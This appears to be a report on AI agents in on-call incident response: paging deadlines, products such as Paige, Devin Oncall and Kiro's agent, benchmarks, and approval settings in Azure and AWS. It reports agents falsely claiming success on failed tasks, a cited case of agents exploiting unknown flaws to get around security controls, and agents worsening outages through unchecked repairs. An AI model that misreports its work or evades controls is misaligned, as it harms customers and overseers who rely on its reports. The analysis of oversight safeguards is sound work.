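| 0.3 | 13% | after 10 minutes |
| 1 | 33% | after 5 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | at once |

Each row amounts to a deadline, "page after N minutes unresolved". A deadline is the right kind of rule if a fault becomes less likely to clear the longer it lasts and the harm per minute does not fall. Under those conditions, once paging becomes the better choice, it remains so unless new evidence arrives.

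An agent that understands the evidence can do better than a fixed timer. If it finds corrupted customer records after two minutes, it should page someone immediately rather than wait for a 10-minute deadline. If a database restart is known to take 12 minutes, the same deadline will wake someone just before the problem goes away. But a timer does not depend on the agent's assessment of its own progress. In Shaikh's simulation, misleading signals made the junior escalate less when it should have escalated more, and a timer would have fired anyway. A sensible gate therefore pages when the agent's belief falls below the threshold or when the time runs out, whichever comes first. The agent may page early, but should need someone else's approval to postpone the page.

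The rule omits the engineer's response time because, when every minute does the same harm, a 20-minute response adds the same amount of harm whether the page goes out now or in five minutes. Response time matters when the harm per minute grows, for instance as a backlog of orders builds up, because a late page then adds minutes when each one does the most harm. It matters most when there is a point of no return. If a disk will be full in 40 minutes, the engineer needs 15 minutes to start work and clearing space takes 10, the page has to go out within 15 minutes. If the escalation policy waits five minutes before trying a second person, the page has to go out within 10 minutes to leave time for that.

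The deadline should also count from the start of the fault, not from the alert. A CuSum can estimate that start, because the evidence for a change begins just after the last reading at which the sum was zero. If the sum left zero at 03:00 and the alert came at 03:10, a 15-minute deadline runs out at 03:15.

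## Alongside the engineer or ahead of the engineer: PagerDuty's Paige and Devin Oncall

A company can have an agent start work when an engineer is paged or before. PagerDuty's agent, Paige, normally starts at the same moment as the phone call, which may be called parallel paging. Devin Oncall, from the AI company Cognition, investigates first and then pages an engineer if it needs one, which is agent-first paging. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes another agent-first system, in which the agent applies written criteria to decide whether an alert can wait until morning.

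### Where Paige starts

An event that reaches PagerDuty first goes through the customer's event rules, which can drop, suppress or pause it. If it gets past them, PagerDuty opens an incident and starts the escalation policy.

Paige joins at this last step. According to PagerDuty's *Trigger Paige via Escalation Policy*, a manager or administrator turns it on at one level of the policy. While the system pages the engineer at that level, Paige reads the incident, checks how people resolved similar ones, and searches the connected logs and runbooks. It posts its findings on the incident page or in Slack, sometimes with a recommended workflow. It doesn't replace any step in the policy or delay any page. PagerDuty's *SRE Agent on Escalation Policies now available for Early Access* (2026) dates the feature to 31 July.

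Paige runs after the event rules, so it cannot correct their mistakes. The rule that accidentally silences every event without a severity field also prevents an incident from opening, so Paige never starts.

If the rules pause an alert for five minutes, Paige also waits five minutes and starts at the same time as the phone call. An agent that worked during the pause could often finish its triage without delaying anyone's page, since the team has already accepted the wait. In a case study at Adobe's online shop, *Agentic Observability* (2026) reports that triage took an engineer an average of 13.3 minutes by hand and 1.8 minutes with an agent's help.

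### Triage "without waking a human"

PagerDuty's announcements sound more ambitious than this arrangement. Russo (2026), in *New enhancements to PagerDuty’s SRE Agent*, promises faster triage "without waking a human". This is true in a narrow sense, because a workflow can start the agent as soon as an incident opens, and the agent may have a diagnosis before anyone acknowledges the page. But the page still goes out, so the responder still has to wake up, although for less time. In Russo's example, checkout errors rise by 15%, the agent connects them with a database migration and recommends a repair, and a responder clicks a button to run it.

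In July, PagerDuty (2026) described a case in which the page was probably unnecessary. The company uses a language model to grade the answers of its chat assistant, and a low score opens an incident. A low score is only a sign of a possible problem, and an engineer can rarely fix a drop in relevance within 15 minutes at two in the morning. In this case, the score for how well the assistant chooses its tools fell below its threshold. A responder brought in the SRE agent (another name for Paige), which found a real but minor decline and recommended closing the incident with some follow-up work.

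The agent's finding was useful, but it came after a responder had started work. PagerDuty plans to have the agent classify incidents by whether they need a person, which would make Paige part of the notification gate. It also plans to have software automatically measure a low score again, so that random variation in a small sample doesn't page anyone.

### Devin Oncall

Cognition makes Devin, an agent that writes software. *Introducing Auto-Triage* (Cognition, 2026), published in May, describes Devin investigating alerts and bug reports as they arrive. Devin posts a summary, tags the right owner when the problem needs a person, and can propose a code change. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents a version that also repairs live systems.

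Reducto, one of Cognition's customers, gives the clearest account of when Devin pages an engineer. Devin handles most engineering alerts there first. It often fixes medium-severity faults itself, or writes and tests a code change, and then pages an engineer to review the work. Reducto's chief technology officer says engineers mostly no longer get paged.

This is a customer's statement on the vendor's website. Pages may have fallen because Devin is solving the problems, or because it is dismissing some that people should hear about. Reducto could check which by counting the faults that its customers reported first.

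Another episode from Reducto is better evidence for the product. Devin noticed a worrying trend across several alerts and opened an incident on its own. Reducto's production alerts fired much later, when failed requests began to climb, and Cognition credits the early warning with greatly reducing the impact. Burn-rate rules are designed to fire only after a fault has used part of the error budget, so an agent that reads weaker signals can be faster. The risk was also low, because a mistake would have caused one false page and suppressed nothing.

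AngelList, which runs a platform for investing in start-ups, reports that Devin identified root causes 3.5 times as often as its in-house tool and handled half of the company's incidents from start to finish. The time Devin spent on the other half before telling anyone would matter more for a decision about paging.

Cognition chooses the model behind Devin and switches to stronger models as they appear. Models differ in how readily they escalate, so a customer should repeat its paging tests after each switch.

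### A second agent that checks the first

Rachleff and colleagues acknowledge that agents still tend to stop at the first plausible cause. Cognition therefore runs a second agent alongside Devin to review its recent reasoning, tool calls and results. The reviewer looks for errors such as treating a correlation as a cause, dismissing contradictory measurements, or confusing the trigger with the underlying problem. If Devin attributes a fault to a recent release only because the release came just before it, the reviewer should flag the error.

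Separating the two jobs has some experimental support. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tested several designs on 1,247 security alerts. An agent that reviewed its own decisions corrected 16 errors but made 79 correct decisions wrong. Another agent, which wrote its own checking questions, corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. In a design with a separate challenger and judge, the judge corrected 31 errors and introduced none.

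That design missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the five common designs each missed at least 40.4%. But the sample is a poor guide to how many attacks the design would miss elsewhere, because two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed rule that escalated everything from those two would have missed only 2.2%, though nobody would know in advance which two to choose.

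A reviewer that reads only what the first agent wrote can also be fooled. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. In some customer-service tests, these false reports accounted for 45% to 48% of all failures. Language models that judged the transcripts detected them poorly, scoring at most 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Software should therefore check in the live system that the fault has gone before an on-call agent closes an alert.

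### What SREGym measures

Cognition supports its claims for Devin with results from *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark of 90 problems built on test applications that run live in Kubernetes. In each run, the benchmark introduces one or more faults, and the agent has 30 minutes to diagnose and repair them.

The agent first submits a written diagnosis. A language model compares it with the known cause by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault is, what it is and how far it extends. To pass, the diagnosis needs at least seven favourable answers. The agent then repairs the system and declares it has finished, and a program checks whether the fault has gone and the application is healthy. A run counts as an end-to-end success only if the agent passes both parts.

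In Clark and colleagues' tests, the best combination of agent and model succeeded in 60.7% of runs. Agents often settled on the first anomaly they found, and some stuck with it even after finding evidence of the real fault. In the nine runs with a failing disk and no added distractions, no agent identified the fault. The agents blamed the application's error handling instead and never suggested examining the disk.

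SREGym-Lite is a smaller selection of 17 faults. Cognition published the best score for each model, in order of when the model became available in Devin:

| Model | Agent software | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
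| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |

The rise from 45.1% to 100% happened between July and October 2026. Models and agent software changed together, so the table cannot show how much Devin contributed. A rival product, CloudThinker, also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the model. With only 17 faults, an agent with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

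SREGym scores agents on diagnosis and repair. Every run contains a real fault, so it doesn't test whether an agent would leave a harmless alert alone, and it gives no credit for calling a person. An agent could score 100% and still page someone for every nightly restart, or never page anyone. Clark and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient for giving an agent access to a live system.

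### A benchmark for the decision to page

At least one operations benchmark scores this decision. *Noise Bench*, from Edge Delta, which sells AI agents for operations, gives a model a batch of alerts that have already paged someone. The model must label each one "page" or "suppress". If it suppresses an incident that needed a person, it scores zero for the whole batch. Otherwise its score combines precision and recall, so false pages also lower the score.

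Each model attempts 17 scenarios (a different set from SREGym-Lite's) three times each. Many would mislead anyone who relies on severity labels. In one, a badly configured rule gives 12 harmless alerts the highest severity. In another, the serious faults grow slowly under low severity labels, and one of them appears to clear by itself before it gets worse. In a third, planned maintenance explains about a dozen alerts, but an unrelated outage happens at the same time.

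On 3 December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 became the first models to pass all 51 trials. GPT-6 Astra passed 96%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90%, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 47%. The best current models can therefore sort a mixed batch of alerts very well when they have the right information.

Noise Bench is easier than real work because it supplies the recent metrics, log patterns, release history and open incidents that a good engineer would look up. In the security experiment with 1,247 alerts, agents had to search for evidence themselves, and many went wrong at that step. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five common designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result may only mean that the agent searched in the wrong place.

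In another way, Noise Bench is harder than real work, because the data are frozen and the model cannot keep monitoring. One of the most difficult scenarios contrasts a metric that levels off safely below its limit with one that keeps rising slowly. A live agent could wait a few minutes and check again.

Edge Delta also tripled the time limit in the current version, after slow connections had caused some models to fail. As a result, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 61% to 82%. The longer limit is fair for comparing models, but during an outage a correct answer that comes too late has the same effect as a missed page.

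*SIR-Bench* (2026), a similar test from security research, also scores whether an agent dismisses an alert, and includes a weight for how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. An operations team could set such a weight for its own incidents, instead of giving every missed incident a score of zero.

### The case for agents as first responders

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond to every alert before a person does, and is building a product to do this. He says engineers set alert thresholds high because each page takes up a person's time. If an agent can investigate an alert for almost nothing, a company could watch many more signals, such as response times that have crept up by 3% or a queue slightly off its weekly pattern. The agent would close false alarms and record its reasons, fix what it could, and page an engineer with the evidence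 when it could not.

This proposal combines two changes with different risks. The first is to have the agent watch signals that nobody watches today. If it wrongly dismisses one, the company is no worse off, and if it notices something, as Devin did at Reducto, the company gains time.

The danger is too many pages. If the new checks produce 1,000 harmless alerts a day and the agent mistakenly pages someone for 1% of them, it would send 10 false pages a day. Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift allows only four incidents a day of any kind. To send no more than one false page a day, the agent would have to judge at least 99.9% of harmless alerts correctly.

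The second change is to put the agent in front of alerts that already page people. If the agent wrongly dismisses an alert, an engineer misses a page they would otherwise have received. Even when investigating an alert takes little effort, whether this change is worthwhile depends on how often the agent dismisses a real fault and how long the mistake lasts.

Tane suggests starting with the noisiest alert, which everyone acknowledges without reading. For two weeks, the agent posts its triage before an engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineer reached a conclusion the agent had missed. This is a safe way to begin, but the noisiest alert is also the least likely to reveal a dangerous agent. If it fires 200 times and never indicates a real fault, an agent that always answers "false alarm" gets every case right. The team should add past alerts that did need a person to the test,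 and repeat it regularly. Google's *AI in SRE* describes nightly evaluations of its operations agents for a similar purpose.

Tane also wants investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects. That engineer has to be awake, so paging the agent first can let someone sleep through a real outage only if the agent is allowed to make some repairs without asking, which Tane's design also permits.

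### Hochstein's reply

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, answered Tane a day later, in August. He compares on-call agents to other automatic control systems. A controller has to be complex to handle many situations, but that complexity makes it harder for people to understand what it is doing when something goes wrong. His examples are the crash of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. He adds that agents can pursue a goal in ways no colleague would, and cites an OpenAI talk about agents that used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls.

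He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully until they meet one that is too difficult, and then to try repairs that make it worse. Engineers will join only after those repairs have failed, and will have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

This is a forecast, but Tian and colleagues recorded smaller versions of it in their test with about sixty faults. One agent took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults it never repaired. In another run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch the safety checks rejected. It then rolled back the faulty release, but too late for the repair to count.

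With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the methods left users with 24% to 51% more degraded service than if the agent had done nothing. Chance may explain part of that, since one of the four took only five actions in three runs. Tian and colleagues also chose inexpensive models over the strongest ones.

Repeated attempts can also help. Stratus, an agent tested in SREGym, can undo its changes and try again. When its first diagnosis of a fault was wrong, it averaged 3.8 repair attempts and still repaired 62% of those faults. Retrying is much less dangerous when the agent can reverse a failed attempt.

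Hochstein's scenario is dangerous because the agent is allowed to change the system before engineers know about the fault. An agent that works ahead of the engineer but can only read data can delay help without making the fault worse. If the agent is allowed to make changes but works alongside the engineer, it can still do damage, but someone is on the way who can stop it. A company that wants an agent to attempt repairs before paging anyone should page someone after the first failed repair, record every change in order, and give the engineer a single switch to stop all further changes. It would decide separately which repairs need approval.

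In Tian and colleagues' tests, one agent repaired 50% of faults in runs with five faults, 18% in runs with ten and less than 1% in runs with about sixty. The short runs were also easier in other ways; for instance, faults stayed open until the end. Even so, it would be sensible for a gate to page a person directly, without waiting for the agent, once several incidents are open.

### What each placement loses when the agent is wrong

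The two placements differ most when the agent mistakes a real fault for a harmless alert.

| The alert is | The agent judges it | Parallel paging | Agent-first paging |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless | harmless | the engineer wakes for nothing | nobody wakes |
| harmless | real | the engineer wakes for nothing | the engineer wakes for nothing, slightly later |
| real | real | the engineer starts at once | the engineer starts after the agent's triage |
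| real | harmless | the engineer starts at once, perhaps with bad advice | nobody knows until something else raises the alarm |

Parallel paging wakes an engineer for a false alarm however good the agent is, while agent-first paging always delays the response to a real fault. If the agent only triages the alert, a delay of 1.8 minutes, the time measured at Adobe, would use about 4% of the shop's monthly error budget during a total outage. Adobe's agent also slowed down during busy periods, when the log system limited its searches, so the delay could be longest in the worst outages.

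If the agent tries a repair before it pages anyone, the delay is much longer. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents took 6 to 22 minutes on average to repair a fault, counting each failure as 30 minutes, the time limit. That would use 15% to 52% of the monthly budget.

If the agent wrongly dismisses an alert, the fault can continue all night. Suppose 40% of the shop's orders start failing at 02:00 and the agent mistakes the fault for planned maintenance. The shop uses up its monthly error budget by 03:48. If nobody notices until 09:00, it has used almost four months' worth.

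In a hypothetical example that combines these losses, 20 of the 100 alerts that page someone today are real. The agent suppresses 95% of the harmless ones, which avoids 76 false pages. It delays 19 of the real ones by two minutes each and wrongly dismisses one, which nobody discovers for seven hours. The total delay is 458 minutes, or about six minutes for each false page avoided. Agent-first paging is therefore worthwhile if the team considers a false page worse than about six minutes of an unnoticed fault.

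The single dismissal causes 420 of the 458 minutes of delay, so a faster agent would barely reduce the total. A timer outside the agent that pages someone whenever an alert is still active after 15 minutes, whatever the agent has concluded, would cut the total to 53 minutes. That is less than a minute for each page avoided, even if a quarter of the suppressed harmless alerts are also still active at 15 minutes and trigger pages.

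Agent-first paging makes less sense for alerts that are usually real. If 90 of the 100 are real and the agent is just as accurate, it avoids fewer than 10 false pages, in exchange for about 25 minutes of delay per page avoided, even with the timer. The shop's burn-rate alert for failed orders is probably one of these, so it should page the engineer immediately while the agent works alongside.

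## What Amazon's Kiro team and Anthropic's reliability engineers leave to people

Companies that build AI agents also use them on their own alerts, and two engineers at such companies have described which decisions their teams still leave to people. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, from August 2026, explains how an agent investigates alarms for the team behind Kiro, an Amazon coding tool that was also mentioned in connection with an AWS outage. The second account is a talk by Alex Palcuie, who works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models running and is much less willing than Somarouthu to trust an agent's conclusions.

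### The 2:33 AM alarm

The Kiro team runs the servers that pass each user's request to a language model and stream the answer back. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an availability alarm fired for one of the models because answers were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a program that checks the ticket queues started an agent session to handle it. The agent is Kiro's ordinary command-line product with the team's written instructions and read-only access to the team's AWS accounts.

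A drop in availability might come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad release or a badly set alarm, and the evidence for each is in a different place. The agent gathered context, measured the problem, classified it and ruled out competing explanations. Its diagnosis, posted 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm, was that answers were stalling without an error, customers were affected, and the cause was either a bug in production or the way capacity was scaling. The agent also recommended a next step and linked each claim to the query behind it.

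The on-call engineer read this and typed one sentence, which Somarouthu gives as either "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". The first would presumably pass the problem to another team, and the second would keep it with Kiro's own engineers. The agent had narrowed the possible causes to two, and the engineer decided who would work on the fault.

It is less clear when the engineer's phone rang. Somarouthu writes that engineers no longer start investigations at 2:33 but review finished ones at 2:46, which suggests that alerts go to the agent first. In a total outage, a wait that long would use 31% of the online shop's monthly error budget. The wait does little harm if the engineer could not have acted without the diagnosis. But if she could have undone a recent release at 2:40, customers waited longer than they needed to.

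In a typical month, the agent completes about 250 investigations unattended, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. It costs as much per month as nine of Kiro's most expensive subscriptions. About 96.9% of its tool calls only read data.

### A separate rule for each action

The Kiro team found that no single level of autonomy suited everything the agent does. In the same week, engineers told it to stop asking permission to draft code changes and told it never to resolve a ticket. They keep such rules in a text file that the agent reads at the start of each session.

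| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read logs, metrics and tickets | allowed, with read-only credentials |
| Draft a code change | allowed without asking, because a person must review it anyway |
| State a conclusion | only after testing and ruling out competing explanations |
| Post in a thread that customers can see | one short message, with the details in a separate work log |
| Resolve a ticket | never |
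| Change a ticket's severity | never |

The rule on posting followed a mistake in which early versions of the agent posted every step of an investigation in places customers could read. The posts were accurate but far too long, and Somarouthu found that other teams judge the agent by its worst comment.

Somarouthu does not explain the severity rule, but severity often determines who is told about a fault. Increment's *What happens when the pager goes off?* (2017) surveyed more than thirty technology companies and found that severity almost always determined whom to contact and what to do next. At Amazon, high-severity events had to follow a standard process, while each team chose its own process for minor ones. Atlassian alerts on-call staff at any hour for its two highest severity levels but waits until working hours for the third. If an agent there lowered a 2:33 AM incident from the second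 level to the third, it could prevent a page without changing the paging system.

Raising the severity is less risky. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, gives an example in which a checkout fault spreads to a second region 13 minutes after an engineer declares the incident. The person in charge raises the severity, and the software automatically pages more responders and notifies the company's leaders. If the escalation was unnecessary, it has disrupted some people's evening. Rootly and PagerDuty both advise responders to choose the higher severity when they are unsure.

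Kiro's rule forbids agents from raising or lowering a ticket's severity. An agent that discovers a fault is spreading can report it on the ticket, but a person has to raise the severity. A team could instead let agents raise severity, with a limit on how many pages they can trigger, and let only people lower it.

The team also enforces some limits outside the text file. An unattended session that requests administrator rights gets an error. Each credential lasts for one session and covers only the task that the agent declared. Somarouthu does not say whether the ban on resolving tickets is also enforced outside the file.

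A company that uses PagerDuty can enforce such a ban by giving the agent a read-only key. Anthropic's *Connect PagerDuty* tells customers to do this for Claude and warns that a read-write key would let it acknowledge and resolve incidents. If the agent acknowledges a page while the engineer is asleep, the escalation policy stops and nobody else gets a call.

### Ten agents and one ticket

The Kiro team starts one agent session per ticket, so a fault that sets off ten alarms can have ten agents investigating it. If each agent concluded that another team had to act, that team would receive ten tickets about one problem.

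To prevent this, the agents share a record of escalations and add to it with a conditional write, a database operation that succeeds only if a stated condition holds. The natural condition here is that the record has no entry for the incident yet. The first agent's write succeeds, and that agent files the ticket. The other nine agents' writes fail, which means that a ticket exists or is on its way.

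Checking the record and writing to it have to be a single operation. Otherwise, two agents could check it at the same time, find nothing, and both file a ticket.

This method works only if the agents recognise that they are looking at the same incident, and Somarouthu does not describe how they do. AWS's DevOps Agent uses a language model for this step. When a new incident arrives, the model compares its components, region and timing with those of active investigations, typically from the past 20 minutes. It can link alarms that share no label, but like Alertmanager's grouping, it may combine two unrelated faults, for instance if they start at the same time in the same region.

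A crash could also suppress the only ticket. If an agent adds its entry to the record and stops before filing a ticket, the other nine will assume the job is done. Kiro's sessions sometimes get interrupted, so an entry should expire unless the agent adds a ticket number within a minute or two.

### Where Claude is strong

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie told the QCon London software conference that Claude does not fix Anthropic's incidents by itself. He said his team might not need to hire so many people if a language model could handle on-call work. But since January 2026, he has often turned to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards.

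He divides an incident into four steps: observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. He considers Claude superhuman at observing because it can query every metric at once, writes the queries with almost no mistakes, and doesn't get bored after 2,000 lines of logs.

Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve, when server errors began to rise on Claude Opus 4.5. He asked Claude to investigate, and it traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude looked at the failing requests. They came from about 200 accounts, and each contained exactly 22 images. Claude then found that someone had created roughly 4,000 accounts in the same period, with the same email pattern, at nine a minute. The other 3,800 had not yet sent a request, and Claude concluded that this was fraud.

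Palcuie, an experienced engineer, said he would have looked only at the errors and filed a bug for the team that owns the code. He would not have paged the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve, but the agent's search turned up a reason to do so.

Claude also helps people who know the system less well. When some servers began crashing, a colleague who had not yet trained for on-call work gave Claude the logs. Claude found the file and line where the program failed before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of the logs.

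### Where Claude mistakes correlation for cause

Palcuie's main objection concerns a type of incident that Anthropic often has. While a language model writes an answer, its servers keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text already processed. If the servers lose this cache, they have to reprocess many prompts from the beginning and may not have the computing power to do so.

On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Each time he asked, Claude said that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. The extra work actually came from losing the cache. Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. He can add a note about this pattern to its instructions, but he expects it to make the same kind of mistake in the 99 other situations the note doesn't cover. He warned that a new engineer would believe Claude's explanation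 immediately, and concluded that "we can't trust LLMs for incident response".

Data on customer traffic and cache reuse can help distinguish the two explanations. Customers are sending more prompts if demand has risen, whereas a cache failure can leave traffic level while the servers reuse fewer stored results.

Kiro's agent made a similar distinction a week before the 2:33 AM alarm. Errors on another new model looked like a model-wide capacity shortage. The agent matched each error to the servers that had handled the request and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers. A general shortage should have affected the other groups too. The agent then tested whether the groups had unequal quotas, which exposed a bug in a system that Kiro depends on.

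The requirement to rule out competing explanations exists for such cases, and Somarouthu says it brought more improvement than any new model did. It works only if the agent thinks of the right explanation. An agent that never considers a lost cache can rule out fraud and a bad release and still wrongly conclude that demand has risen.

An engineer can sometimes test a suspected cause by changing something. When Claude reports that a recent release is the root cause, Palcuie treats it as one of several possibilities. If the release is easy to undo, he undoes it and checks whether the errors fall. That is better evidence than a correlation on a graph, although the errors would also fall if the fault was about to clear anyway.

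On ambiguous questions, the Kiro team also consults models from three providers in parallel and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. This avoids relying on a single model's stated confidence, which is often far too high. Agreement is stronger evidence when the models make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in one case out of 1,000. If the same misleading graph causes all three to err, that rate could be one in ten. Somarouthu gives no figures for how often the models disagree or how often they are right when they agree.

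If the models disagree about whether to page someone, the deadline for paging should keep running while the agent gathers more evidence.

### Letting an agent decide that nobody is needed

A capacity shortage and a lost cache both need an engineer, so Claude's mistake about the graph would not by itself cause a missed page. A missed page is more likely when the wrong explanation suggests that the fault will pass. An agent that blames a brief rush of customers might reasonably keep monitoring instead of paging someone while the real problem continues.

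Palcuie's experience therefore supports letting Claude add pages, as in the fraud case, more than letting it cancel them. He recommends still paging the engineer and giving the agent the alert's query as soon as the page arrives, so that the agent has gathered the first evidence by the time the engineer reaches a computer 5 to 10 minutes later.

Palcuie spoke in March 2026 about models that are now several releases old. The newest ones do far better on tests of diagnosis and sorting alerts, and he expected such progress. But those tests do not include his graph, so a team with similar incidents should try its current model on those incidents before relying on the higher scores.

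Another team at Anthropic already lets Claude decide which alerts can wait until morning. The team looks after continuous integration, the system that builds and tests code changes before release. In Anthropic's sample rule, Claude pages the on-call engineer if the error rate exceeds 2% for more than five minutes outside a known deployment period. Otherwise, it records the event in a file of lessons.

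A wrong decision here mostly delays Anthropic's own engineers, so the team can accept more risk than a team whose mistakes could cut off customers. The sample rule would be dangerous for the online shop because it would page nobody if a release broke 40% of orders during a deployment, even though changes to live systems cause most outages. A safer rule would ignore small increases in errors during a deployment, but page someone if the error rate passed a higher limit or stayed high after the deployment ended.

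Anthropic's *How monitor-watch prompts work* advises teams to list known false alarms in a channel's settings so that Claude skips them. The list needs regular review, like any rule that blocks alerts. The same guide describes a routine that posts only when something has changed. This keeps the channel quiet, but engineers cannot tell an uneventful night from a routine that has stopped running unless it also posts regularly to confirm that it is working.

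### When an agent learns the wrong lesson

Both companies let agents learn from earlier incidents. Kiro's agent has 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation, and reads only the one that matches its ticket. After an unfamiliar incident, it drafts a new playbook or a change to an existing one, and engineers review the draft. The team also stores each correction an engineer makes and includes it in every later session.

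That store of corrections once filled up with rubbish because the software saved whatever text was pending when a session was interrupted. This included raw comments from tickets, which later sessions treated as advice. In a notification gate, a passing remark such as "probably the usual false alarm" could teach an agent to dismiss the next real fault. The team now checks the format of each lesson before saving it and removes bad entries every night. The format check will catch stray comments, but it won't catch a wrong lesson that is correctly formatted.

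An outdated line in a reference document caused a similar problem, ending up in several tickets before a person noticed. When a session goes wrong, engineers now ask the agent which document misled it and correct that document as well, which takes about five minutes.

Palcuie sees the same risk in postmortems, the reports that teams write after incidents. Claude can turn a chat channel and a meeting transcript into a readable draft, but it tends to settle on a single root cause. It also lacks history that nobody wrote down, such as why a team never tested its backup database. His team tells Claude to mark anything uncertain with a note for a person, and does not treat the report as official until someone has resolved every note. Otherwise, people can end up relying on a wrong explanation in the next investigation.

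### Whether the engineer can still judge

The engineer could type her one sentence at 2:46 because she, or someone before her, had learned how the system fails. Palcuie worries that engineers will lose this knowledge if agents handle the easier incidents. Junior staff would get little practice before facing a fault that the agent cannot solve. Experienced staff would feel less pressure to fix the causes of pages that no longer wake them.

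USENIX's *AI Agents for Incident Response*, slides from a March 2026 conference talk, goes further and asserts that human oversight fails because people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions". The Kiro team addresses this by linking every claim to the query behind it so that engineers can check the evidence, but this helps only if they open the links. A team could test whether its engineers do by occasionally running a drill in which they receive a finished diagnosis that contains a mistake.

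### The missed pages that nobody counts

These accounts show that agents can do useful work on real incidents, and they describe failures that a benchmark might not include. They cannot show how often the agents are right, because the teams chose which incidents to describe. Somarouthu is also promoting a product that Amazon sells. Palcuie's doubts are more persuasive because his employer would benefit if customers trusted Claude to be on call.

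Some companies publish accuracy figures. Elastic reported that its security triage agents were right only about 60% of the time when they had little context beyond the current alert. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections over thousands of runs, but these cover only the mistakes somebody noticed.

Neither Somarouthu nor Palcuie reports how many pages were missed. In an unknown number of Kiro's 250 investigations a month, the agent decided that an alarm was harmless. The continuous-integration team reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, but that figure excludes alerts that Claude leaves until morning if they never become incidents.

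Kiro's ban on resolving tickets offers some protection because a wrongly dismissed alarm stays in the queue, where a person may find it. But someone who should have been paged overnight might not find it until morning.

To count such errors, a team could look up every fault that a customer or colleague reported first and check whether the agent had dismissed an earlier alert about it. Engineers could also re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts, but the sample would need to be large. If they checked 250 dismissals and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%.

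## Which actions need approval: Azure SRE Agent and AWS DevOps Agent

The Kiro team wrote its own list of what its agent may do alone, but most companies start from a product's settings. Those settings differ between Microsoft and AWS. Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent can repair a live system without approval if one setting allows it. The AWS agent asks a person for approval before every change. AWS now calls it AWS Ops Agent, though much of its documentation still uses the old name, DevOps Agent.

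### Azure: one setting for each response plan

In Review mode, the Azure agent investigates, proposes a fix and waits for someone to click Approve or Deny. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change immediately and reports afterwards.

Customers can set the mode in more than one place, which makes mistakes easy. Each new agent's global mode is Review, but that mode applies only to response plans and scheduled tasks that have none of their own. Incidents reach the agent through response plans, which match them by severity, service, type or words in the title. According to Microsoft's *Incident Response Plans*, each plan has its own mode, which is Autonomous by default. An engineer who sees "Review" on the settings page and then creates a plan with the default settings has allowed the agent to restart production servers without approval, if it has permission to reach them.

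Scheduled tasks also keep their own mode, so a company that switches the global mode to Review still has to check each task and plan. Azure SRE Agent creates a "quickstart" plan when a customer first connects an incident tool. Microsoft advises customers to delete it once they have their own plans, because overlapping plans can process an incident twice. If the two plans had different modes, the agent could make a change under one while an engineer was still considering it under the other.

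Microsoft's advice on choosing a mode is inconsistent. The run-modes page recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test systems, health checks and reports. *Incident Response Plans* recommends Autonomous for the most severe outages and Review for lesser alerts. The first approach guards against wrong changes in production, where they do the most damage, and the second avoids delay when an outage is severe. But an approval gate should depend mainly on the harm a wrong repair could do, and severity measures only the harm of the fault. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent may act alone on a critical database fault but needs approval for faults in the gateway that receives customers' requests, which typically call for undoing a release. A team could reasonably do the opposite, because a bad database change can be much harder to reverse.

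Permissions also affect which actions need approval. If Azure SRE Agent lacks permission for an action, it asks a person for temporary access, even in Autonomous mode. A company can therefore require approval for every change by giving the agent read-only access. But one missing permission can also unexpectedly leave an agent in Autonomous mode waiting overnight for someone to respond.

Only people with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve actions in Review mode. If a company gives that role to managers but not to on-call engineers, the engineer who answers a page cannot approve the fix.

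### Messages that nobody approves

Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so emails, Microsoft Teams posts and queries to outside data sources go ahead without approval. For more control, a customer can add a tool access policy, which sets a tool to "allow", "ask" or "deny" and overrides the run mode. A customer can also add a hook, which is a check that runs before or after particular tool calls.

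By default, the product treats notifying people as less risky than changing systems. That is correct for a message to the on-call engineer, because a false page may only interrupt her sleep, while a page that waits for approval can be missed. The agent also has to be able to request approval without needing approval for the request.

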